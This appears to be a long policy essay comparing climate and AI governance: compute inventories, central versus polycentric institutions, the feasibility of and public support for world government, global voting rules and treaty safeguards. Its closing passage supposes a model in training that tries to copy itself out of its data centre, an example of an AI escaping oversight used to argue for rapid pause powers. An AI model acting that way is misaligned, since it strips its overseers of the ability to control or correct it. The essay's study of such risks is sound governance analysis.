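A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice, compared with a year under the Paris Agreement. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. A longer notice period might deter governments that fear being trapped from signing, but someone worried about AI risk might see four months as a serious flaw, since any member could be free of the limit that soon.

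### What would an AI inventory count?

Countries report their emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and others can check the figures. EDGAR (2025) estimates emissions for every country by one consistent method. Such estimates are not exact. Carbon Brief reports that UNEP estimated global emissions in 2025 to be about 0.16 billion tonnes lower than the year before but could not be sure that they had fallen. Still, a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it.

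The closest equivalent for AI is computing power. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The supply is easy to trace at its source because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Ownership is also concentrated in five companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. An international register of large computing clusters therefore seems feasible, at least if governments along the supply chain cooperate.

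A register would show who could train a dangerous model, but not who was doing so. Epoch AI reports that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier laboratories. A data centre that could complete a training run in a month with all its chips could complete the same run in ten months with a tenth of them, while using the rest to run models for customers. Inspectors who only counted chips could not tell this from ordinary business.

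Computing power is also a poor measure of what a model can do. Stanford HAI cites a model that achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Because of such improvements, Finke expects a fixed limit on training to slow AI without stopping it. Emissions limits set in tonnes don't have this problem, because the damage done by each tonne won't double in a few years.

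Nuclear inspection is a closer comparison, though Hatz finds researchers divided over how much it resembles inspecting AI. Many proposals treat advanced chips like uranium, as a physical ingredient that governments can control. But chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to detect, and someone who steals a finished model does not need the chips that trained it. Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms treaties, argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying those treaties if governments concentrate on hardware and start developing the methods early.

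Until such methods work reliably, an AI inventory could support early warning and public debate, as emissions inventories do, but it could not prove that a rival had kept to a ban.

### One institution or many?

Cihon and colleagues weigh the merits of a central body for AI by looking at climate governance and trade. Climate governance is spread across many bodies, while trade has had a powerful central one, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

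A central body can stop rules from contradicting one another. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. No institution had authority over both the ozone and climate treaties to settle the conflict, and governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. The WTO, by contrast, has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules, so a central body's power can also hinder environmental protection.

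Central institutions are also easier for small participants to follow. Poor countries and campaign groups cannot afford to send experts to dozens of meetings, so a system with many separate institutions tends to favour governments and companies that can. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none.

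But a single institution gives lobbyists one target, and if it fails, everything it covers suffers. It may also adapt poorly to changes in the technology. Cihon and colleagues think a poorly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation because it would block something better. They also describe a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. A central AI body would face this trade-off with the countries it most needed as members, as the Paris negotiators did with the United States.

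Their paper leaves the choice open, and Barrett's classes help narrow it. Governance by many centres suits emissions cuts fairly well, because a cut made by a city or a small group of countries still helps when others do nothing. It suits a ban on a dangerous AI system much less well, because a single gap in coverage can defeat the ban. Other tasks can follow other models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the WTO as a model for settling disputes, the World Health Organization for building expertise in poorer countries, and the Global Environment Facility for funding.

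### Secrets that citizens cannot check

Anyone who doubts a government's emissions figures can download independent estimates and publish the difference without permission, and nobody can use the data to build a weapon. This gives the public information from outside the institution, which is one of the things accountability requires.

An AI inspectorate could not publish nearly as much as a climate body could. Its inspectors might see a company's training methods, its customers' data or a flaw that would let an attacker steal the model. Publishing this information could harm the company and help a hostile government. The public would therefore mostly have to trust the inspectorate when it announced that a laboratory was safe, and few outsiders would know enough to complain if it failed to act.

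The IAEA has faced a similar problem for decades. Because it has to protect commercial secrets, it gives detailed findings to its member governments and publishes broader conclusions. An AI body could similarly publish its rules, the dates of its inspections and whether each company had passed. This would help people notice overdue inspections, but it wouldn't help them tell whether the inspectors had asked the right questions.

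Governments have good reasons for some secrecy, but nuclear history suggests that they should not expect too much from it. Hatz summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. The same secrecy kept American voters from knowing about the bomb until their government had used it. Hatz also cites Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety, which found that countries need a good deal of trust to share complex safety technology, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

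### Easy to reach, hard to represent

Controlling AI is more practical than controlling emissions because there are few frontier developers. An agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of the computing power in AI clusters, while a climate agreement between them would cover about 40% of emissions. Inspectors would also have far fewer sites to visit than if they had to check every power station, farm and car.

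This concentration also weakens the position of other countries. Countries outside the six largest emitters produce 38 per cent of greenhouse gases, so the big emitters need their cooperation and have to offer something for it, such as money or more time. Most countries have no comparable bargaining power over AI. Taiwan has some because of TSMC, and so does the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that make the most advanced chips. Kenya and Bangladesh can ask to be included, but they have little to withhold if they are refused.

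Governments still have strong powers over the few companies that build frontier AI, but Chesterman thinks they may have little incentive to use those powers for a common purpose. Blomquist and colleagues want broad cooperation that does not dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states. A body with 193 equal members could dilute that responsibility if it let a few companies present their own failures as humanity's shared problem.

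Singapore's foreign minister told the UN that a durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with "the most advanced models, the deepest pockets", as Garekar reports. The quickest route to a limit would leave most states out at first. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, which would cover almost all frontier development with 33 signatures. Finke also assumes that the danger extends to all of humanity and that the signatories would press other states to join. Until those states joined, about 70 per cent of the world's people would live under governments with no vote on the limit.

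## Would a democratic world government last, and do people want one?

A democratic world government would give everyone a vote, including the people whom an AI treaty between China and NATO would leave out. But critics expect it to end in tyranny or civil war, and many assume that hardly anybody wants it. These claims are about facts as much as values, yet Koenig-Archibugi complains in *The Universal Republic* that evidence has played only a marginal role in the debate. He tries to supply some.

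He divides the question of whether a world state is possible into whether it is viable and whether it is achievable. A world state is viable if, once it exists, it has a reasonable chance of lasting and working as intended. It is achievable if it can be reached from the world as it is now. An institution can be one without the other. The League of Nations was achievable, since governments founded it in 1920, but it did not prove viable.

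### A model of how democracies survive

Koenig-Archibugi studied national democracies because there are no world democracies to observe. Using data on most countries over 120 years, he built a statistical model that predicts how long democracy will survive in a country based on its geography, economy, culture and society. He then used the model to estimate how long democracy would last in a hypothetical state with the same characteristics as the world as a whole.

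With enough variables, a model can fit the past by chance. It might link the fall of several democracies to their rainfall, which would be useless for predicting anything else. Koenig-Archibugi used a machine-learning method called the lasso, which guards against this by charging for every variable. An ordinary model gives each variable a weight, choosing the weights that make its errors as small as possible. The lasso chooses the weights that minimise

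errors + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where each *w* is the weight on one variable and λ sets the size of the charge. Suppose an ordinary model gives income a weight of 0.8, diversity 0.3 and rainfall 0.1. If the variables are unrelated and the charge takes 0.2 off each weight, income keeps 0.6, diversity keeps 0.1 and rainfall drops out. Researchers usually set λ by hiding part of the data and checking which value best predicts the hidden part.

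The lasso can give a variable a weight of zero even if the variable has an effect. If rich countries also tend to be less unequal, it may keep income and drop inequality, because income carries most of the same information. This is fine for predictions about ordinary countries, but it could mislead for a world state, which would be moderately rich and extremely unequal.

Koenig-Archibugi (2025), in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*, calls the probability that a world state would stay democratic in the long run "rather high" and similar to the average for countries that have been democratic at some point since 1900. That group includes New Zealand, but also Weimar Germany, where democracy lasted fourteen years.

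His summary gives no percentage or margin of error, but *Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* uses data on political regimes from 1800 to 2018 to estimate a characteristic lifetime of 244 years for democracies and 69 for autocracies. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, a democracy with that lifetime would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 66 per cent chance of lasting a century. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies use different data.

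A one-in-three chance of failure within a century is also more serious for a world state than for a single country, because there would be nobody outside to restore it. If 100 separate democracies each faced that risk, about 67 should survive, and they could help the others recover, as the Allies did in West Germany after 1945.

### Where the world differs from a country

Income is a modest reason to expect a democratic world state to last. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that high economic development is the main thing that sustains competition between parties. Average income worldwide is roughly the same as in Brazil, so a world state would be much richer than the poorest democracies but much poorer than the safest ones.

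The world is also less unusual in its inequality and diversity than critics suppose. Global income is about as unequally distributed as income within South Africa, which has been a democracy since 1994. Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages and has held competitive elections since independence in 1975. These are only two cases, but they show that a country can be nearly as unequal or diverse as the world and stay democratic for decades.

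Size is different because the world has nearly six times as many people as India, the largest democracy ever. Predicting from a formula fitted to countries therefore means extrapolating far beyond them, with only a handful of very large countries to show the pattern. The usual margin of error assumes that the pattern continues, so it would not include the uncertainty about whether it does.

Every country in the data has also had neighbours, so the model cannot estimate what difference they make. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study of premodern societies, lists conquest among the immediate causes of states' collapse. A world state would be safe from conquest, but it would also lose the pressure that other democracies put on a government that cancels elections, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

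Democracy can survive in a state that is breaking up. The United States held a presidential election in 1864, during its civil war. A world state that lost China might remain democratic but could no longer enforce a worldwide limit on AI training. Koenig-Archibugi's test therefore bears more directly on Hannah Arendt's fear of tyranny than on Kenneth Waltz's fear of civil war.

He acknowledges that his answer depends heavily on his assumptions and that some readers may find them dubious. He sets them out so that other researchers can replace them and see whether the answer changes. The test still shifts some of the burden of proof to people who think diversity or inequality would doom a world democracy, since they now have to explain why these have not doomed more national ones.

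### Getting there

The model starts with a world state that is already democratic, so it does not explain how one could form. Under Koenig-Archibugi's definition, a universal republic would admit only populations that chose their representatives in free and fair elections. Most people now live under governments that would not allow such elections, so the first members would be a smaller and probably richer group than the world population he simulates.

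He rules out conquest because he thinks resistance would be insurmountable. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the world has 27 million active-duty soldiers and paramilitaries. States would have to pool their sovereignty by agreement, as the American states did in the eighteenth century and the Australian colonies in the nineteenth.

Those precedents involved more coercion than they seem to. Rhode Island stayed out of the new American union until 1790, when the Senate voted to cut off its trade. Its convention then ratified the constitution by 34 votes to 32. In 1933, about two-thirds of voters in Western Australia chose to leave the Australian federation, but the British Parliament declined to act on the result, and the state is still a member. Australia stayed united and democratic only because the secessionists gave way peacefully.

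A world state would need many governments to be willing at the same time, which Koenig-Archibugi admits is unlikely. Suppose it could not start without five particular governments, and each would agree in one decade out of five. If each decided independently, all five would be willing in about one decade out of 3,125. A shock that frightened them all at once could raise the chance to as much as one in five. This is one reason supporters of world government often expect it to follow a catastrophe.

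Sceptics often argue that some necessary condition for global democracy is missing. In *Is global democracy possible?*, Koenig-Archibugi (2011) checked such arguments against the history of democratic transitions and of changes in how states relate to one another, and concluded that global democracy is not impossible. He accepts the political scientist Michael Zürn's point that this reveals little about whether it is likely. In his book he asks only whether the idea deserves serious consideration, without estimating its likelihood, and part of his answer rests on what citizens think of it.

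### What 42,000 people said

For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed about 42,000 people online in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They chose respondents to match each country's population by age, sex and region, and in most countries also by education. Together, the 17 countries have 54 per cent of the world's population.

The researchers randomly divided respondents into groups. One group was asked whether they supported a world government, with no further description. Another read about a democratic one, in which "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation" would represent people worldwide. A third read about one with the right and the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read both descriptions. Because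 the groups were random, any sizeable difference between them should come from the wording.

| World government described as | Support, counting each country equally | Support, counting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Either description raises support by nearly 20 points when countries are weighted equally, but combining them adds little more. Perhaps many people object mainly to being under an undefined power, and almost any reassuring detail helps. In ten countries during the pandemic, Ghassim and Pauli also asked people about a democratic world government focused on problems like COVID-19, and 72 per cent supported it.

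The population-weighted figures depend heavily on China and India, which account for two-thirds of the weight but only about 2,300 respondents. People who answer online surveys in India or Kenya are also unlikely to be typical of those countries, even when their ages and regions match those of the population.

When fully described, a world government had majority support in every country except the United States. Support ranged from 75 to 82 per cent in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary, but was only 56 per cent in Russia. In the United States, 55 per cent of those who gave an opinion opposed it, and 70 per cent opposed a world government when given no description. Nearly a third of the American sample did not answer, compared with 1 per cent or less almost everywhere else.

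Support tends to be higher in countries that are more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. It is hard to tell which of these matters most, because the sample has only 17 countries and wealth, freedom and power often go together. The pattern is a problem for anyone hoping to found a world state by consent, because its keenest supporters often live under governments that they cannot vote out or that have little influence, and the country with the most to give up is the one where people oppose the idea.

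American opinion isn't fixed, though. Ghassim and Pauli cite other surveys in which most Americans supported a "global democracy" with a world parliament, or a supranational organisation able to make binding decisions on global problems. WFM Canada, which campaigns for world federalism, also reports in its *International Poll* broad support across countries for binding decisions over purely voluntary agreements.

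Wording can lower support just as easily. Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*, by a board member of another campaign group, points out that a world state is much less popular when a question mentions giving up national independence or sovereignty than when it mentions problems that nations cannot solve alone. Neither wording includes both the loss of sovereignty and the problems a world state might solve.

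*Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim's survey of a similar number of people in 17 countries, found that most do not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. People may like the idea of a world parliament without thinking they urgently need one or being angry about the present system.

### Climate policy and AI rules

Surveys on climate policy come closer to a real decision because respondents in some of them learn what the policy would cost. Adrien Fabre and colleagues asked people in the United States and four western European countries about a Global Climate Scheme. It would cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to emit, and use the money to pay every person on Earth about $30 a month. The researchers told Americans that the scheme would cost a typical American about $85 a month. Still, 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans supported it.

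People might say they support the scheme only because it sounds generous. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) describes a list experiment that Fabre and colleagues used to check for this. One group sees a list of policies, and another sees the same list plus the scheme. Everyone reports only how many policies they support, so nobody has to admit to opposing the scheme. The difference between the groups' averages gives the scheme's support. For example, averages of 1.9 and 2.5 would mean that about 60 per cent support it. The researchers found no sign that people had exaggerated their support.

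They also found that six out of ten respondents preferred a political programme with the scheme to one without it. If the scheme made no difference, five out of ten would have preferred the programme that included it, so the scheme would probably help a candidate a little and is unlikely to make one lose.

Surveys about AI find strong support for international rules, but their questions seldom include the drawbacks of those rules. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters expected international law to play a part.

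In early 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed more than 3,000 American voters arguments for and against an international agency to regulate large AI projects, then asked their opinion. About three-quarters were in favour, including most Republicans. Americans who dislike the phrase "world government" may still accept a body with real power over one subject.

These surveys predate the events of 2026, which have probably made AI risk feel more real to many people. They also leave out the hardest questions: whether respondents would obey a ruling their own country voted against, or accept a limit if they suspected China was breaking it.

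### What is the support worth?

Much of the public support for a democratic world government is mild. When Ghassim and Pauli described one limited to global issues, 17 per cent of respondents strongly supported it, 24 per cent chose "support", and 28 per cent chose "somewhat support", the weakest positive answer. The survey offered no neutral option, so some people in this last group may have had no real opinion. If three-quarters of the group changed their minds during a campaign, total support would fall below half.

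In late 2004, about seven in ten people in France and the Netherlands told EU pollsters that they favoured a constitution for the Union. The following spring, 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected the actual text. Some were punishing their governments or objecting to particular clauses, but anyone proposing a world constitution would face the same problem, because people can support the idea in large numbers and still vote against every version of it.

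Cost also affects public support. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights, although a poll that spring had found about 60 per cent in favour. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013 that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States were more willing to back a global climate agreement if it cost less and more countries took part. They also preferred a small penalty for countries that missed their targets to no penalty.

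The best evidence about losing votes comes from a 2022 study of UN reform by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera. They showed people in six countries different combinations of rules for the UN. People widely supported keeping or increasing its authority and representing citizens more directly, but their preferences varied with whether their own country would gain or lose influence. Indians, for example, have more reason than Americans to like a parliament with seats based on population. The support is real in the sense that people had noticed how the rules would affect their country, but no single set of voting rules would please everyone who says they want a world democracy.

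### Why haven't governments followed?

Governments often ignore public opinion on subjects that do not decide elections, and few people choose a party for its views on world government. According to *Public international redistribution in high income countries*, even policies with strong stated support in rich countries, such as taxes that would send money to poorer ones, rarely come up in public debate. A politician who takes up such a policy risks opposition from those who would pay for it and can expect to gain few votes from the rest.

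People also underestimate one another's willingness to act. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that 69 per cent of people across 125 countries were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but that on average they thought only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. Politicians may make the same mistake. People who believe a policy has no chance have little reason to campaign for it, which makes it more likely to fail.

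Leaders also have their own reasons to resist a world authority. A prime minister who hands over control of energy or AI policy gives up power now in return for benefits that may arrive after she has left office. Even a government that wanted to follow its voters could not set up a world authority alone. It could offer to join one, but it would give up no power until the United States and China made the same offer.

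## Which designs give a global body power and keep it under control?

A government deciding whether to join a global authority would want to know who could outvote it and how it could leave. Both depend on the authority's design. Koenig-Archibugi compares his universal republic with two rival designs that also try to combine global rules with democracy.

In the universal republic, national and local governments keep most decisions, and the constitution prevents the elected world government from taking over more subjects by its own decision. A confederation of democracies is a voluntary association of democratic states, close to what Kant settled for. Polycentric democracy spreads power across many bodies, some of them private, with no common structure over them. One version is Macdonald's plan to give people control of the organisations that already affect them.

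A limit on AI training would work differently under each design. A universal republic could pass a law and send its own inspectors to the companies. In a confederation, each government would promise to enforce the limit on its own companies, and citizens could punish only their own government for breaking that promise. Under polycentric governance, one body might track chips while another tested models, and each would need its own way of answering to the public.

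Supporters of a confederation worry that a world state would contain permanent minorities, who would lose almost every vote they cared about. *Could global democracy satisfy diverse policy values?* (Koenig-Archibugi and Hale, 2018) tested this with opinion polls covering 86 per cent of the world's population. It found that dissatisfaction with policy and the risk of persistent minorities would be no greater in a global democracy than in individual states. Opinions within countries are already very diverse. But the polls measured general policy values, and a group that shares the majority's values can still lose every vote on a specific issue, such as how to protect its own coastline.

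A confederation also leaves political minorities unrepresented. Democracy Without Borders explains that it mainly represents the executive branches of governments, so people who voted for the opposition have nobody speaking for them at the global level. A world parliament could include opposition members too.

### When one issue depends on another

Koenig-Archibugi's main argument against polycentric democracy is that people's views on one issue often depend on what happens on another. Climate policy and AI, for example, are linked by electricity. Someone might support closing coal-fired power stations quickly, or expanding AI data centres, but oppose doing both at once for fear of power cuts.

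Suppose three voters rank the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close coal only | Expand AI only | Neither | Both |
| Ben | Expand AI only | Close coal only | Neither | Both |
| Chi | Both | Close coal only | Expand AI only | Neither |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi vote on whether a climate agency should close the coal plants and whether an AI agency should let data centres expand. If they each vote for their favourite outcome, Ana and Chi pass the first measure, and Ben and Chi pass the second. The coal plants close and the data centres expand, which is the result that Ana and Ben like least.

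A single parliament could compare the combinations instead. Closing coal without expanding AI would beat doing both, or only expanding AI, by two votes to one, and would beat doing neither by three to none. This example is a smaller version of one in Xia, Lang and Ying's *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, where five people vote separately on a swimming pool and a tennis court and get the result that four of them rank last.

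The two agencies could avoid the mistake by voting one after the other. If the climate agency votes first, it closes the coal plants, and Ana and Ben then vote against expanding AI. If the AI agency votes first, expansion wins and the coal plants stay open, unless Chi sees this coming and changes sides. The order of the votes can decide the outcome, and nobody in a polycentric system is in charge of setting it.

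A single body can make similar mistakes if it takes issues one at a time. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* shows that rational voters who know one another's preferences can still reach a result that all of them rank near the bottom. Comparing whole packages would prevent this, but ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 packages, too many for anyone to rank. In practice, politicians bargain instead, and *A problem with referendums* argues that legislatures handle linked issues better than referendums because their members can trade votes and take decisions in sequence. This supports a world parliament over both separate agencies and a world referendum.

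Governments can make such trades without a parliament. *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations* (Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont, 2026) simulated climate talks in which software used countries' private preferences to find packages covering several issues. The software found deals that were better than the alternatives for some countries and worse for none. But real governments might misstate their preferences to get a better deal, and voters would struggle to judge a package that software had assembled from confidential information.

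Linked preferences, where people's views on one issue depend on what is decided about another, are a strong argument for handling energy and long-term AI policy together. They matter much less for an order that stops one training run for two weeks, because few people's views on coal depend on whether that run is stopped.

### The cost of a single centre

A parliament that sets both climate and AI policy can weaken either one as part of a deal. Oil exporters might support weak AI rules, for instance, if the countries with AI companies agreed to a looser limit on emissions. If separate agencies handled the two issues, these countries would have to get each policy weakened separately.

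Cihon and colleagues give the World Health Organization (WHO) as an example of capture, citing undue corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, which made it harder to dispel suspicions about links with drug companies. An external review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. Cihon and colleagues also mention the International Labour Organization, which struggled to reform its rules in the 1990s. They fear that the public failure of a flagship AI institution would discredit better proposals that came later.

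Culp and Sawyer (2024), in *Post Post-Cold War Democratic Theory*, report that the republican critics Buckinx and Ronzoni reject federal world democracy for a related reason, which is that they think citizens would not monitor it closely enough. But monitoring fifty bodies is no easier than monitoring one. Democracy Without Borders notes that polycentric models often rely on representatives whom nobody elected, and Koenig-Archibugi sees this as a general problem of accountability. For example, fishermen cannot vote out a campaign group that claims to speak for them when it gets something wrong.

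The choice between separate bodies and a single government is partly a choice between kinds of error. Separate bodies make smaller mistakes, and they can copy whichever one does better. A single government can do more damage, but people can more easily tell who is to blame.

### Who could outvote whom

Whatever its design, a body that makes binding decisions needs a voting rule. Three common ones give very different people the last word.

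If each state has one vote, small countries can outvote large ones. According to Voronoi's *Most Countries in the World Are Small Countries* (2025), 51 per cent of UN members have fewer than 10 million people each and together have about 4 per cent of the members' total population. Those countries could win a simple majority. The UN General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, and the geographer Joseph Schwartzberg calculated for WFM Canada (2017) that the 129 least populous states could reach it with little more than 8 per cent of the world's population. The 65 least populous, with about 1 per cent, could block a proposal that every other state supported.

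Under one person, one vote, a 1,000-seat assembly would have one member for about every 8.3 million people. Worldometer's 2026 populations give these results for the seven largest countries.

| Country | Share of world population | Seats out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 178 |
| China | 17.0% | 170 |
| United States | 4.2% | 42 |
| Indonesia | 3.5% | 35 |
| Pakistan | 3.1% | 31 |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 29 |
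| Brazil | 2.6% | 26 |

These seven would have 511 seats, enough to outvote all the other countries combined if their members voted together. India and China alone could block anything that needed a two-thirds majority. Countries with fewer than about 4 million people, such as Jamaica and Mongolia, would get no seats after rounding down. Based on the population figures in INED's *All countries*, Asia would have about 586 seats, Africa 191 and Europe 90. Elected members might vote by party instead of by country or continent, as they mostly do in the European Parliament, but that isn't guaranteed.

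Schwartzberg proposed a double majority, under which a General Assembly resolution would bind every member if two-thirds of the voting states supported it and those states contained at least half of the world's population. Neither the small states nor the seven most populous countries could impose a decision on everyone else, but either group could block one. If India and China both objected, a resolution would need the support of governments representing more than three-quarters of the rest of the world's population.

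Schwartzberg also wanted to weight each country's vote by the average of its share of world population, its share of payments to the UN budget, and an equal share given to every member. If every country paid what it currently owes, China would have about 12.5 per cent of the weight, the United States 8.9, India 6.5 and Tuvalu 0.17. A government that withheld its payments would lose some of its weight. Schwartzberg thought all this was possible without amending the UN Charter. That is doubtful, because the Charter lets the Assembly do little more than recommend.

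None of these rules would let the United States and China block a limit on AI, even together. They have two votes among 193 states and about 21 per cent of the world's people, but around 90 per cent of the computing power in AI clusters, so they would have good reason to stay out. One compromise, borrowed from the ozone treaty, would require a majority of the countries that host large data centres as well as a majority of the rest. If 30 countries counted as hosts, 16 would have to agree, so neither superpower would have a veto. Weighting the hosts' votes by computing power would probably persuade the United States to join, but only by giving it a veto.

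### People without free elections

Giving each person equal weight in a global body doesn't help people whose government chooses their representatives. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies. Autocracies govern 74 per cent of the world's people, and the most repressive of them, closed autocracies, govern 28 per cent.

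If the governments of closed autocracies filled their countries' seats, they would appoint about 280 of the 1,000 members. These members would also carry more weight than elected ones because they would vote together, as instructed. If India's 178 elected members split 100 to 78, they would shift the result by 22 votes, while the Chinese government's 170 appointees could shift it by 170.

Koenig-Archibugi's universal republic would avoid this by leaving a country's seats empty until it holds free elections. But then either the global limits would apply to people in countries without free elections, whom nobody had consulted, or those countries would be exempt. A confederation of democracies has the same difficulty, because it could include the United States but not China.

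Someone would also have to decide which elections are free. Nord and colleagues count India as an autocracy, a label the Indian government has rejected. Counting it as a democracy would raise the share of humanity living in democracies from 26 per cent to about 44 per cent. Whoever decided how to classify India would therefore have more influence over the assembly than most of its members.

A partial answer is to separate the right to be heard from the right to vote. Exiles, independent lawyers and people chosen by lot could give evidence on behalf of those who cannot elect anyone, without claiming to be their representatives. An AI agency could also hear complaints directly from individuals, so they would not need their government's permission to object.

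### What happens to safeguards in practice

A narrow mandate limits the damage a body can do, but members can widen it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could originally establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not name the culprit. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it assign blame, over Russian objections. Many people would consider that an improvement, but states that had joined an organisation without this power now belonged to one that had it.

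Expiry dates have a mixed record. They force politicians to vote again on the powers they granted, but frightened politicians tend to renew them. In 2001 the US Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after repeated extensions. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and renewed it six times. By the time it ended two years later, parliament had written several of its powers into ordinary law.

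At the Security Council, an expiry date also changes who benefits from the veto. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 without an end date, so the United States and Britain could keep them in place for years after other members wanted to ease them. Its sanctions on Mali needed regular renewal, and Russia ended them in August 2023 by vetoing a renewal. An emergency power over AI that needed unanimous renewal would lapse the first time any member refused to renew it.

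Courts have done better, at least for individuals such as Kadi. Judicial review works best when the court can suspend an order quickly, which the European courts did not do in Kadi's case.

Independent inspectors need both access and protection from the governments they inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the executive council of the OPCW, which implements the treaty, can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty, but no government has used it since the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because each fears being inspected in return. An AI inspectorate should therefore be able to start inspections itself. The OPCW's leadership has also been vulnerable to its members, who dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, in 2002 at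 the urging of the United States. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

North Korea showed how a state can misuse the right to leave a treaty. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A treaty can reduce this danger by requiring a state that leaves to return equipment or answer for breaches it committed as a member, but it can do little about knowledge the state has already gained.

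### Assemblies, elected and chosen by lot

A parliamentary assembly could question a global agency in public and perhaps dismiss its director. UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* argues for adding such an assembly to the UN, because parties outside national governments have no representation there. Czech president Václav Havel made a similar proposal in 2000 for a UN with one chamber for governments and another elected by the world's people.

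Most plans start with members of national parliaments and postpone direct elections. The General Assembly could probably create such an advisory body without a Charter amendment, which permanent members of the Security Council could block. It is uncertain whether the body would gain power later. The European Parliament began as an appointed assembly and now helps make laws, but the Pan-African Parliament, founded in 2004, was still only advisory twenty years later because too few governments had ratified a protocol to strengthen it.

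A global body can choose its members by lot instead of by election, as the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis did in 2021. Its organisers used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 places. Local groups recruited several candidates near each one, and a second lottery selected 100 people who roughly matched the world's population by age, sex, education and views on climate change. The members included people from China and other countries without free elections.

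The members met online for 68 hours over about eleven weeks, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the climate conference in Glasgow that November. Negotiators had no duty to respond to it, and it had no clear effect on what they agreed. Meeting online kept costs down, whereas France's climate convention of 2019–2020, which brought 150 citizens together in person, cost more than €5 million. President Macron had promised to pass on nearly all the convention's proposals unfiltered, but the government weakened many of them, and the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

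The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* reports that ISWE, a foundation involved in the 2021 assembly, has since used a Global Citizens' Assembly to bring citizens into climate governance. It also describes forums on AI in Taiwan, where software helped moderate discussions among hundreds of people. About 450 Taiwanese joined a March 2024 forum on fraudulent online advertising, including deepfakes. Legislators were already looking for an answer, unlike negotiators at the global climate talks, and within months they passed a law requiring large platforms to verify advertisers.

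Companies have held assemblies too. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University asked roughly 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. The assembly crossed national borders, but Meta chose the subject and kept the right to ignore the answers.

An assembly of a hundred people is a small sample of humanity. If half the world supported a policy, chance could easily produce an assembly in which 40 or 60 per cent did, and the chance of including anyone from Tuvalu would be roughly one in 8,300. Culp and Sawyer also describe the philosopher Annabelle Lever's objection that equal lotteries may leave vulnerable minorities at greater risk from the majority than elections do. Voters also cannot remove members who decide badly. Assemblies chosen by lot seem best suited to questions of value, such as how much risk from AI to accept. An elected or appointed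 body would then have to respond publicly to their conclusions.

### Stopping a training run

Suppose an agency's only power is to pause AI training runs anywhere in the world. Inspectors report that a model in training has tried to copy itself out of its data centre. A vote of 193 governments would take too long, so a few officials have to act before anyone else can judge whether they are right.

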